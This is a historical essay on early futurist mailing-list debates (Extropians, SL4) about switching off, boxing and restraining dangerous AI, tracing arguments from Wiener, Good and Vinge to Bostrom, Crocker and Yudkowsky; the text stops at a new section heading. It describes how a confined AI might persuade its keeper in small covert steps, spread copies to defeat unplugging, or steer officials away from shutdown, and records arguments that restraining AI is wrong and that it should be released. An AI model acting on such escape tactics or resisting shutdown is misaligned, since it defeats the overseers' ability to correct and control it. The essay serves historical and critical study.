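# How Arguments About Switching Off Dangerous AI Evolved on Early Futurist Mailing Lists

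## The mailing lists, their archives and the arguments they inherited

Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, subscribers to a handful of email discussion lists debated what people could do about an artificial intelligence that turned out to be dangerous. The Extropy Institute, an American organisation for people who wanted to overcome human limits through technology, opened the oldest list, Extropians, in 1991. SL4, a smaller list devoted mainly to superhuman AI, followed in 2000. The subscribers were programmers, students, economists, philosophers and science-fiction readers, and few worked on AI for a living. Some of them, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, later did much to turn AI risk into a field of research.

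Three arguments kept recurring. One, the shutdown argument, starts from the observation that computers can be unplugged, so somebody can switch off an AI that misbehaves. The term also covers the replies, most of which try to show that nobody would switch the AI off in time or that the AI would prevent anyone from trying.

Boxing means running the AI on an isolated computer with only narrow channels to the outside, such as a text screen, so that it can do little besides answer questions. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the AI and can release it. Volunteers later played this role in the AI-box experiments.

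According to the dependence argument, people will hand over one job after another to machines that do it better, until switching the machines off would do more harm than anyone could accept. This could happen even if no machine escapes or is hostile. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought a version of the argument to a wide readership in 2000.

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human's. List members often called it a "Power", a word from the novels of the mathematician Vernor Vinge. The singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable to humans. A seed AI is a program built to improve its own design repeatedly, with each improvement helping it make the next. In a hard takeoff, this process takes the AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or hours, which leaves very little time to use an off switch. A soft takeoff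 takes years. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent by design, so that restraint is not the main safeguard.

### The lists and how they descended from one another

New subscribers to the Extropians list received an information file, which the list's manager reposted in October 1996 when somebody asked for the rules (McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). Artificial intelligence was one of many topics in the file, alongside life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology, space colonisation and "voluntary approaches" to political institutions. The file also included a note that many subscribers called themselves libertarians. Subscribers expected technology to go well and distrusted regulators, so a proposal to restrain machines by law started at a disadvantage in the list's AI debate.

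*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a browsing tool that went online in 2026, gives an idea of the list's scale. The original list's surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 a day. The tool's announcement also repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the programmers Hal Finney and Wei Dai, and Julian Assange. Membership is weak evidence that someone took part in the arguments about AI, because many members seldom wrote and many of those who did had no interest in the subject.

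The first split came in the spring of 1999, when Yudkowsky, then nineteen, announced a list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible (Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*). He named the Extropians list as its parent and gave three standing complaints about it: there was too little talk of what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. The new list was restricted and semi-confidential, and its charter all but banned argument. A member could post an article, another could respond, and the author could answer once. Anyone who wanted to go on had to write a new article or take the argument back to the Extropians list, so the debating stayed there.

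SL4 was a different kind of offshoot, and people did argue there. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the list's first email went out on 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute was centred on Yudkowsky's work and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The name SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level in Yudkowsky's ranking of ideas about the future by how much they would shock a listener. He had suggested that people cannot think clearly about technology several levels beyond what they are used to. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant writes that SL4 split off so that people could talk coherently about the top level, and that general AI was the biggest topic.

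When SL4's owner, Yudkowsky (2002), announced the list's first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and said it preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. SL4 never fully separated from its parent list. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server for that first meeting, and in 2004 SL4's chat page still listed sl4.org as running on the institute's machine.

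Three other lists are closely related. Extropy-chat is the Extropians list under a new name. A subscriber at the time says, in the discussion under the 2026 tool, that the old list had technical trouble and restarted on a new platform with most of the same people. Wta-talk was the discussion list of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998, and its politics were broader than the Extropians'. The AGI list, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel ran, drew people who were trying to build general AI and who tended to ask whether a given danger would arise in a system they could actually write.

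From 2006 much of the conversation moved to blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias from that year, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of LessWrong in 2009. Often the same dozen people continued an argument from one venue to the next. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, for example, lists threads that Dai started on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. During this period he also ran the everything-list, which discussed the idea that all possible worlds exist.

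### How an argument ran by email

When a subscriber sent a message to the list's address, the software copied it to everyone on the list. Anyone could reply, and the reply went to the whole list unless the writer changed the address. It kept the original subject line with "Re:" in front. The writer would quote a few lines of the earlier message, each marked with an angle bracket at the left edge, answer them directly underneath, and then do the same with the next few lines. The archive software later sorted the messages by date, author, subject and thread, a thread being a message and its replies.

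Because people answered line by line, a good reply to one sentence could leave a message's main point untouched, and a message with five points might get an answer only to the weakest. Threads forked and drifted from their subject lines, so the official rules of the Extropians list survive under the subject "Snipe Snipe Snipe". A thread ended only when people stopped writing, which could mean that they agreed, were bored or had found a more enjoyable thread. An index from the *Extropians* archive for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day, so an objection that had drawn no reply by the weekend would probably never get one.

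The rules had a similar effect. The information file told newcomers that the list was no place for debating the basics, and warned that arguments for a natural death at sixty, or for socialised medicine, were likely to be "refuted, and finally ignored". Subscribers seem to have treated other questions they considered settled the same way. Silence in the archive is therefore poor evidence that an objection had been answered or that it had prevailed.

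### What survives

Almost nothing from the first five years of the Extropians list is publicly available, and the people best placed to know why have given conflicting accounts.

Muehlhauser (2012) wrote in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, that discussions before 1998 were private by agreement among subscribers, and that publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. He had collected the posts from 1998 onward. Dai then put up a searchable mirror of the collection and noticed that it also contained posts from 1996 and 1997. He asked why, and the reply in the comments was "I probably got the year wrong."

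The messages support the correction. According to McFadzean's October 1996 file for subscribers, their posts would appear in a publicly accessible archive. Three years later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quoted an older member, Harvey Newstrom, who explained that the list had once been only for paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky, who had believed that the list began in 1996, replied in capital letters and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

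Newstrom was right about the rules but probably wrong about the loss. In August 1996 Finney mentioned in *Re: The Extropian Principles* that he had joined the "(original)" list in August 1991, had spent the day reading very old posts, and might repost some once he had his archives to hand. So at least one private copy existed. Fragments also turn up on neighbouring lists. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, Wilson (1994) forwarded the list's traffic figures to the Cypherpunks, a cryptography and privacy list with an overlapping membership. The simplest reading is that the list was closed until some time in 1996, that it reopened that summer under new rules with a public archive, and that later writers misremembered the date.

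There may be a second, later gap. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* describes a repository that covers 1996 to 2003 and an official extropy-chat archive that begins in October 2003, which would leave at most a few months missing. A commenter on the 2026 tool says the gap between the two archives is about a year and a half. These accounts can't both be right about the same copy of the archive, so anyone tracing an argument through 2002 and 2003 should allow for missing messages. The semi-confidential Singularitarian list is another gap in the record. SL4 is better preserved, since Dai keeps a mirror of that list too.

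Even where the messages survive, their dates are not always reliable. Each message carries the time on its sender's computer, and some of those clocks were wrong. The August 2000 index lists messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036.

All of this weakens any claim that an idea "first appeared" in a given post. The oldest surviving message about boxing, for example, shows only that the idea had reached the list by that date. By then subscribers had been talking for five years, including 1993, when Vinge published the best-known argument against confinement. A co-founder of the Extropy Institute writes in the Roots of Progress newsletter that subscribers were discussing many ideas now considered prophetic from the early 1990s. He may well be right, but he has a stake in the claim, and the posts that would settle it are missing. Claims about who came first in the older literature are not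 much more reliable. Even Muehlhauser's careful timeline has no entry for Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 published a clear argument about switching machines off.

### The off switch before the lists

Samuel Butler's essay *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) predicted that machines would overtake people and called for all machines to be destroyed immediately. People began discussing the milder remedy of switching machines off as soon as electronic computers existed.

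Alan Turing raised the idea of switching off an intelligent machine on BBC radio in May 1951, in a talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?". He said that if a machine came to think more intelligently than people do, they might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but as a species they would still "feel greatly humbled". He was granting the switch for the sake of argument and did not try to show that it would fail. In a second talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he dropped this concession. He said that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and should be expected to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians disagree about how far he was teasing, but neither talk explains how a machine with an off switch would come to be in charge.

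One inherited argument came from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disputed the belief that people can intervene at any time in a machine they have made. He cited checkers programs that learned from their own games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. Such a machine worked fast, and its programmer no longer knew what it was doing at each stage.

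Wiener went on to argue from feedback that a person steering something needs both the power to change its course and the information that a change is needed. He compared lacking that information to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch but no timely information is in the same position. When a machine handles its data faster than its makers can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." His everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

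The argument is strong because it assumes little. Wiener's machine has no wish to survive and need not be cleverer than a person; it only has to be fast and opaque. He concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The argument does not cover a danger that unfolds slowly enough to notice. For that case Wiener had only a looser remark about slavery, that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have directed his less intelligent Roman master.

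I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, addressed the slow case directly. In 1965 he had described an "intelligence explosion", in which an "ultraintelligent" machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he discussed the suggestion that people should simply stand ready to cut the power.

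Good's reply, which Muehlhauser reprints, describes a machine built to give advice. It first recommends who should operate it, choosing older men who are not worried about losing their jobs, and recommends that they be well paid. Later it replaces the operators with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early steps don't involve breaking a rule or touching the switch, and each recommendation would look reasonable to the person who approved it. Good concluded that people should watch a machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

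The story is weakest at the start, where Good assumes without giving a reason that the machine would care whether it stayed on. It also requires a long series of officials to accept the machine's advice on the subject where they have most reason to be suspicious. Still, this is nearly the modern shutdown argument, in which the switch still works but the people around it are under the machine's influence. Good wanted an association to study such dangers and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. Instead, almost no one seems to have read the paper for its treatment of this subject for forty years, so list members who told similar stories around 2000 had most likely worked them out themselves.

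### Restricting what the machine knows, and what it can reach

The case against boxing also has a political version, which is older than the technical one. A 1966 passage by Cade is still known mainly because Muehlhauser quotes it, though he leaves the work out of his list of references, so the wording rests on his transcription. Cade imagined a government that builds a superhuman machine at great national expense and therefore wants to use it for major policy decisions. Limiting the data the machine receives would worsen its political and economic judgement, but leaving the data unrestricted would in effect surrender the country to that judgement.

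Cade then considered rivalry between nations. He argued that a nation guided by such a machine would quickly dominate the others, so each must either hand control to "mechanical ministers" or fall under a nation that already has. This dilemma links boxing to dependence. A box is safe to the extent that it keeps information from the machine, but the machine needs information to be useful. The dilemma is weaker than Cade made it sound, because restriction comes in degrees and a machine that knows only chemistry might be very useful to chemists. But he did recognize that the machine's owners would press to open the box.

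Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the technical version, and this was the one that people on the lists knew. He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and considered whether anyone could prevent it or contain it. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", and asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner: locked at home, with limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a period of years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. (Muehlhauser's quotation has the prisoner "confined to your house" where this text has "locked in your home".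 Vinge issued the essay in more than one version, and the argument is the same in both.)

The prisoner experiences a million times as much time as the keepers, so one day outside is a million days inside, or about 2,738 years.

| Time for the keepers | Time for the prisoner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

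The AI could scheme for ten years in a little over five minutes of outside time. If its keeper went home for the night, it would have well over a thousand years to think about their last conversation.

But the same ratio means that if the keeper needs thirty seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost a year for it. The prisoner's speed gives it time to plan between messages, but no extra messages or facts about the keeper. That speed is useless if the keepers take one answer, switch the machine off and check the answer for a decade. Vinge's argument works against a box whose keepers hold a running conversation with the machine and act on what they hear. It is much weaker against the strictest form of Drexler's proposal, in which people examine results at their own pace.

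Vinge thought the example understated the problem, because a human-like mind running very fast was only "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind, and he illustrated the gap by asking whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The comparison makes a strongly superhuman prisoner more alarming than the table suggests, but it also means that time alone cannot solve a problem that is beyond the prisoner's kind of mind. For a merely fast prisoner, the argument depends on whether a patient human could talk their way out.

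Vinge had a separate objection to building restraint into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted model. He said much the same about legal bans, arguing that the military and economic advantage of each advance is so great that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This repeats Cade's point about rivals. It also applies to the off switch, although Vinge doesn't mention one in his passage on confinement, because an owner who shuts a machine down loses ground to those who keep theirs running.

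The Extropians' 1996 information file listed books for newcomers to read before they joined in. The list included Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec, a roboticist, thought people had little choice but to press on towards intelligent machines. The list included nothing by Wiener, Good or Vinge.

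## 1996 to 1999: whether a superintelligence would need restraining

In August 1996, near the start of the surviving Extropians archive, subscribers discussed whether intelligent machines would compete with people in a thread called "Thinking about the future". Anders Sandberg thought the two would mostly occupy different niches. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, replied on 26 August that there could still be a dangerous period, because he expected superintelligence to arrive before good robots did. The machines would then need people for physical work, which would give people some leverage, but they would also inhabit the computer networks that ran everything important and could use them for extortion on a huge scale. He wanted researchers to think about the values and motivations they were building into the machines.

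Hanson replied the same day that More expected too much of values and too little of institutions. He pointed out that the United States is seldom at war with Mexico and that tall people have not slaughtered short ones. He credited military deterrence, criminal law and mutual need, and thought affection had little to do with it. In his view, people had little to fear from AIs that owned property and had allies among nations and companies, as long as nobody had enslaved them, although such an AI might well take someone's job by doing it better for less money. His argument implies that restraining an AI could make things worse, since a slave has no stake in the institutions that keep the peace.

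### The oldest surviving exchange about the off switch

Hanson told Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, on 27 August that deterrence prevents violence among agents with a wide variety of values. On 30 August Bostrom asked whether a somewhat malicious AI would therefore behave itself because harming people was illegal and the police would come. Hanson said yes, adding that in the worst case people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and might kill its kin as well if that threat was too weak.

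Bostrom's reply of 3 September is the earliest known message on the list about switching off an AI. He granted that people would switch off a moderately superhuman AI if it misbehaved in a laboratory. If it was running a banking system, the losses could be large, but total destruction was unlikely unless somebody had given it a nuclear arsenal. A machine a million times faster than a human brain, however, might steer a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, and look perfectly decent throughout. How well this worked would depend on how many regularities of social life were still undiscovered, and on how close society already was to some disaster, such as a deadly virus escaping from a medical experiment. He thought a single malicious AI of this kind could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

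As in Good's story of the advisory machine, the switch works, but nobody sees a reason to use it. Bostrom's version is more careful because it depends on how predictable societies are to a sufficiently clever observer, which nobody knew. He also described society as "quasi-chaotical", with small disturbances often leading to large and unexpected results. That would help a machine whose goal any catastrophe would satisfy, but hinder one pursuing a particular outcome over many years.

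Hanson conceded that one mean AI far ahead of the rest of the world would have everyone at its mercy, as would one person with sole control of nuclear weapons. But he didn't expect any AI to get that far ahead, so he thought AIs could police each other. Bostrom replied the next day that an AI able to redesign itself might win before anyone else realised there was a contest. If progress was slower, the other AIs would in effect be the first one's offspring, and might inherit its values. Policing would also fail if sufficiently intelligent minds tended to converge on the same values and correctly concluded that it was best to annihilate humans. Bostrom asked, in brackets, whether in that case "we should perhaps let it happen".

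Hanson's deterrence needs rough parity between the AIs, so much of this dispute was about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Dan Clemmensen, the subscriber with the strongest views on that question, thought a malicious AI would need weeks, not decades, and that malice was unnecessary. Clemmensen had argued on 30 August that the superintelligence that mattered was one that wanted to become more intelligent. It could hire people by letter or telephone, using bank accounts it had arranged, until it had built its own tools. It might then gather the mass of the solar system and convert it into computing hardware, which would be "unhealthy for the humans".

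In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) doubted that a very intelligent mind would keep a destructive aim. Bloodlust in people usually gives way to other desires, and most of a superintelligence's many projects would go better with human cooperation. Forste also recommended the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices make use of local knowledge that no central planner could collect. On this view, a machine would have little reason to spend resources replacing five billion people who already had their own sensors and hands.

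Clemmensen answered on 4 September that many goals would be best served by maximizing computing capacity, and that an AI pursuing any of them might wipe out humanity incidentally. This was a good reply because Forste had treated destruction as one aim competing with others, and Clemmensen showed how it could be a by-product of many aims. The Hayekian argument holds only while people remain the cheapest source of knowledge and labour, and Clemmensen's scenario already included a point at which the hiring of people ended. *a double feature on the extropians*, a later reader's account of the archive, describes constant surprise at how much of the modern discussion was already there in 1996, and this thread is an example.

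### "The Powers will be ethical"

In November the argument shifted to whether anyone ought to restrain such a mind. Musick (1996), in *Transforming Ourselves*, thought restraint was a good temporary solution, though he believed the machines would eventually become too smart for it. Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, considered restraint a mistake from the start.

"The Powers will be ethical," Yudkowsky wrote on 22 November. He thought they would deduce the Meaning of Life and build their motives on it, discarding evolved human instincts such as survival. They would never fight each other, because the right side of any dispute would be obvious to all of them. If human life had any true meaning, the Powers would know it at once and would upload people by copying their minds into computers.

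The view combines three assumptions: that there is a moral truth, that a sufficiently intelligent mind will find it, and that such a mind will then act on it unless something in its design interferes. The last assumption led Yudkowsky to oppose restraint. On 8 December, when somebody suggested permanently fixing certain values in a newborn Power, Yudkowsky replied in capital letters that this line of thought was the greatest known danger to humanity. He ranked it above nuclear war and grey goo, a runaway swarm of self-copying nanomachines. He argued that a protected goal would interfere with whatever ethics the Power worked out for itself. Sooner or later the Power would start working around the restraint, and it would almost certainly win this internal struggle, but emerge emotionally stunted as well as immensely capable. Even if the restraint held, people might end up like those in Jack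 Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect humans so thoroughly that the humans have nothing left to do.

The evidence for all this was thin. Damien Sullivan remarked the next day that he had seen no sign that human geniuses have more complex values than other people. On 28 December, Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer, questioned the underlying premise. He said intelligent robots might well reason their way to benevolence if ethics could be derived from facts about the world, as the novelist Ayn Rand claimed. He wasn't convinced that it could, so he wanted moral codes that only the human creators could override. He called Yudkowsky's warnings about unstable minds speculation, and said he would keep the codes in place until somebody gave him solid reasons to remove them.

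### Crocker's wires and the first boxing dispute

Yudkowsky had objected to tampering with the AI's thinking, so Crocker (1996), in *Goal-based AI*, proposed restricting its hardware instead. On 30 December he wrote that the AI could form any goal, and could even deduce that it should kill him, but its hardware would be incapable of acting on that deduction until the AI had convinced him to trust it. This is the earliest known proposal on the list for what people later called boxing.

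The next day Yudkowsky answered that if any words could persuade a human to let the AI out, a Power would know which ones. It might also use a screen for subliminal suggestion. Restricting it to a teletype would probably prevent outright coercion, but the keeper would still face enormous psychological pressure. He also argued that a friendly Power would be less likely to be released than an evil one, because the evil one could lie. He preferred to program the Powers correctly, give them "ethics instead of emotion" and release them.

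Crocker proposed that if a robot can convince you by valid reasoning that it is safe, then it is safe. He admitted that a malevolent machine might fool a scientist who wasn't critical enough, and that he didn't know how to prevent this, but he still wanted restraints. Yudkowsky thought Crocker badly overestimated people. He argued that the machine would model its keeper, test sentences on "a billion little simulations", and use the ones that worked. Releasing only the machines that persuaded their keepers, he concluded, would free the malevolent ones and lock up "the only beings capable of saving us".

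Neither of them mentioned that a valid argument can rest on false premises. In Crocker's test, the premises would concern the AI's own motives, which the keeper could not check independently. Yudkowsky's reply, like Vinge's argument, works only against keepers who act on what the machine tells them. It is also hard to reconcile with his message of 22 November, because if Powers are ethical, it is unclear where malevolent ones would come from. He would presumably have blamed bad design, including leashes. Crocker's point that an imperfect restraint can still be worth having got no real answer.

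Forste complained that nobody had adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion, which the plan depended on. Yudkowsky replied that he had already posted many kilobytes on it, distinguishing a goal system that justifies itself from a set of priorities left by evolution.

The off switch came up again in September 1997, in a message on the Singularity and the generation gap that reads like Yudkowsky's. Its writer had received letters from sceptics, one of whom "seriously proposed" pulling the plug if the AI started to look dangerous. Someone on the list, who sounds like Crocker, had suggested keeping the AI confined until it convinced people to release it. The writer said that neither precaution would hold *him*, let alone anything smarter, and imagined the AI replying that it was already running on 200,000 computers. That reply answers a plan to unplug a networked AI at a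 late stage, but not a plan that combines the two precautions, because an AI that has never left its box has no copies elsewhere.

### Predicting a mind that nobody can control

For two weeks in September 1998, Hanson tried to get the list to examine what Vinge meant by the singularity. Part of the discussion concerned whether people could predict anything about posthuman minds. In a popular analogy, such minds would be to humans as humans are to insects, and so beyond understanding. Finney pointed out that insects model humans fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps protect it from people who might catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without following their thoughts.

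Finney was writing about prediction, and his examples are less encouraging about control. A butterfly can predict people well enough to flee from them, but it cannot confine them, and cockroaches survive because people have failed to eradicate them.

Vinge took part through messages that Hanson forwarded. He wrote that if he were betting, he would rate a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution" as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Vinge didn't discuss switching anything off, but an intelligence spread over countless small devices would have no single off switch.

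It was just as unclear how long anyone would have to react. Yudkowsky estimated that with computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project behind him, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Replying to an earlier version of this argument, Hanson said that adding researchers to the computer industry had not shortened the time computers took to double in speed, so there was little reason to expect machine researchers to shorten it drastically. Even assuming that computers dominated the economy and kept improving at their current rate, he got a doubling time of about two years. He gave up on the exercise, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

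### Bostrom separates knowing from wanting

Later in 1998 Bostrom directly challenged the moral-convergence view. Yudkowsky had proposed leaving moral questions to the superintelligences. He argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, they would be bound by the same reasoning. If they turned out not to be bound by morality, that would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

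Bostrom objected that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be moral. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason for wickedness to become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He was willing to accept that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but he considered whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge a separate question. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, tie those drives to a moral system that valued human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for.

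The distinction between knowing and wanting matters most because it challenges a step that Yudkowsky relied on but never supported. The wicked geniuses are weaker evidence. They show that humans can be intelligent without being moral, but a defender of convergence could say that no human is intelligent enough to be a counterexample.

Yudkowsky mostly attacked the proposed remedy of programming values into the AI. The programmers might get the values wrong, or two of the values might conflict. A machine told to preserve "humans" under too rigid a definition might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and he would have preferred a quick death. He saw about a one per cent chance that coercing an AI could produce paradise where the alternative was extermination. He also thought that machines should seek correct answers, and that it would be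 immoral even to make sure they were kind to people. This is a serious case against hand-written values, but it gives no reason to think that an AI without them would care about the correct answers once it had found them.

Yudkowsky also objected to delay. He compared the singularity to an enormous truck and said people could at best get run over trying to slow it down. On 7 December 1998 he enthusiastically agreed with Billy Brown, another subscriber, that no group of humans could impose durable constraints on a self-modifying system as complex as a seed AI. Brown asked why, in that case, anyone should build one. Yudkowsky replied that it was mainly to beat the nanotechnologists, since he expected grey goo within a few years.

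Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, compared his own AI design with one he attributed to Bostrom. The two were almost identical, except that Bostrom's AI started with a goal of maximising joy that it never had to justify, while Yudkowsky's had an "interim" goal system. A message on "Posthuman mind control" from the same month went further and denied that an AI needs any initial goals. Depending on its architecture and knowledge, such an AI might come to believe in objective morality, self-preservation, or whatever its programmers told it. This is hard to reconcile with convergence, because it makes the AI's morality depend on how somebody built it.

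Yudkowsky scaled his prediction down. He wrote that he had been happy with the idea of ethical Powers until he admitted to himself that he had no idea what "ethical" meant. His actual prediction was of titanic powers with a purpose he couldn't foresee and no reason to avoid flattening whatever stood in their way, and he hoped that sufficiently intelligent people would approve. He still thought that trying to coerce such powers would be worse.

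### December 1999: it would get out, and it should

Other subscribers disliked restraint for simpler moral reasons. In July 1999 Rak Razam objected that Asimov's laws would create a "slave" class of AI. In November Ross Finlayson proposed hard-wiring those laws and running every AI in a "sandbox", a restricted environment like the one the Java programming language provides. Dan Fabulich asked how Finlayson would like being put in a sandbox himself, especially by somebody a lot stupider than he was.

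Yudkowsky wrote on 24 November that he was now almost certain any superintelligence could talk its creators into letting it out of a sandbox. He argued that human minds consist of parts that interact fairly predictably, and that an oath is only as firm as the reasoning and emotion behind it. He added that he couldn't persuade people like this himself, except perhaps a cooperative and very intelligent target, and then with a ten per cent chance of success. In any case, he thought, it was easier to build an AI without a sandbox, so somebody would do that first.

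The fullest exchange came three weeks later in a thread called "purpose of AIs". Ken Clements reported that he and others had tried to devise ways to prevent a runaway AI, and had found a way around every one. They concluded that stopping it was either impossible or a job for greater minds than theirs. Clements took this as a sign of how hard the problem was. The group had shown that its own safeguards were weak, but this was little evidence about safeguards it hadn't thought of.

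Yudkowsky replied on 13 December that the problem looks worse the smarter you are. He imagined himself guarding an AI with sixteen times a human's processing power and four times his own intelligence. He assumed conditions that favoured containment, with the AI on an isolated computer connected only to a text terminal, but said the first such AI would more likely run on a supercomputer or on thousands of machines across the internet. He wrote that "it might be a fair fight" if he began absolutely determined not to release the AI, but that he would eventually lose if he let it talk and didn't smash the box with a sledgehammer.

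He also explained how the AI would beat him. He knew enough cognitive science to watch for attempts to change his mind, and would destroy the machine if he noticed one. The AI would therefore have to work through covert channels, in steps too small for him to notice, until he no longer wanted to destroy it. Someone willing to talk philosophy with it would be much easier to beat, and a full Power would beat anyone.

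He then said that none of this would come up, because in real life he would let the AI out immediately, as its friend. He believed that anyone self-aware enough to put up a fight would do the same. He thought releasing the AI was correct, and that a keeper who hadn't smashed the box was probably willing to reason and would come to agree.

The message contains a factual claim, that the AI would get out, and a moral claim, that somebody should let it out. The factual claim requires only that the AI be sufficiently more capable than its keeper, so it applies to cruel and kind AIs alike. In 1999 it rested on Yudkowsky's picture of the human mind, and no trial supported it. The moral claim assumes that the AI is good, as in the moral-convergence view that Bostrom had disputed. Yudkowsky used the moral claim to support the factual one, reasoning that keepers who see that release is right will let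 the AI out. But if a keeper releases an AI out of friendship, that isn't evidence that the AI could have overcome a hostile keeper.

Whether someone accepts both claims or only the first makes a great difference. Yudkowsky saw the weakness of boxes as almost good news, because boxes would only delay something good. Anyone who agreed with him about boxes but with Bostrom about morality had a reason not to build the machine until its motives were right. Neither claim rules out the sledgehammer. A keeper who destroyed the machine before talking to it would be safe, but would lose everything it might have offered.

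Finlayson replied about an hour later, by the messages' timestamps. He asked what "ten or twenty times smarter than a human" meant, and whether it measured quality or just speed. He thought people should monitor an AI more closely as it grew in power, and check every output it could use to affect the world. It might argue its way out of the box, perhaps rightly, but people could still keep it out of sensitive places with the same access controls that apply to humans. If the AI turned out badly, he wrote, somebody could simply halt its program. For a distributed AI, that meant being able to stop it on every participating machine, and unfamiliar hardware might call for "more extreme measures".

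These are sensible engineering proposals, and the access controls improve on a single box because an escaped AI would have more people to get past. But Finlayson didn't address the persuasion argument. The AI could also talk to whoever guards a weapons system or holds the command to halt the program. He also didn't say how people would make sure they had found every machine, or who would decide that the AI was "bad for humanity".

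Kathryn Riley asked how people who always assume that the AI is the best judge would know when it was mistaken. If it decided that the human race shouldn't exist and pulled the plug on humans, she asked, would its supporters fight it, or would they conclude that it must be right because it was smarter, and lay down their lives?

### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2004

Five years later Yudkowsky was working on Friendly AI and regarded his old view as an error. He explained the error on SL4 on 29 December 2004, in a reply to a subscriber who had written about making the case for AI to investors. The reply was about how arguing with people who ask the wrong questions distorts your own thinking. Yudkowsky said he would have been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences even if nobody on the Extropians list had bothered him about it, and he blamed an earlier argument. His parents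 and "a number of annoying other people" had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He believed this was false of humans, and defending that belief had set him up to make the later mistake about AIs.

He was reconstructing his bias years later, and he doesn't say which step of the 1996 argument was wrong or whether Bostrom's objection helped to change his mind. His account suggests that the wicked geniuses had made so little impression on him because they resembled a cliché he had been resisting since childhood. He still thought the cliché was wrong about people, but he had mistakenly applied a connection he saw in human minds to machines, which needn't share it.

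Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about prediction. His correspondent wrote that any transhuman intelligence would depart absolutely from what humans can predict. Yudkowsky answered that he used to say the same, when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him, but that he would now start such an AI only after making a very strong prediction about its effects. Otherwise, he thought AI was likely to turn the solar system into paperclips. In 1996, Clemmensen had similarly expected the solar system to be turned into computing hardware.

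## 2000: Bill Joy and the claim that people would depend on the machines

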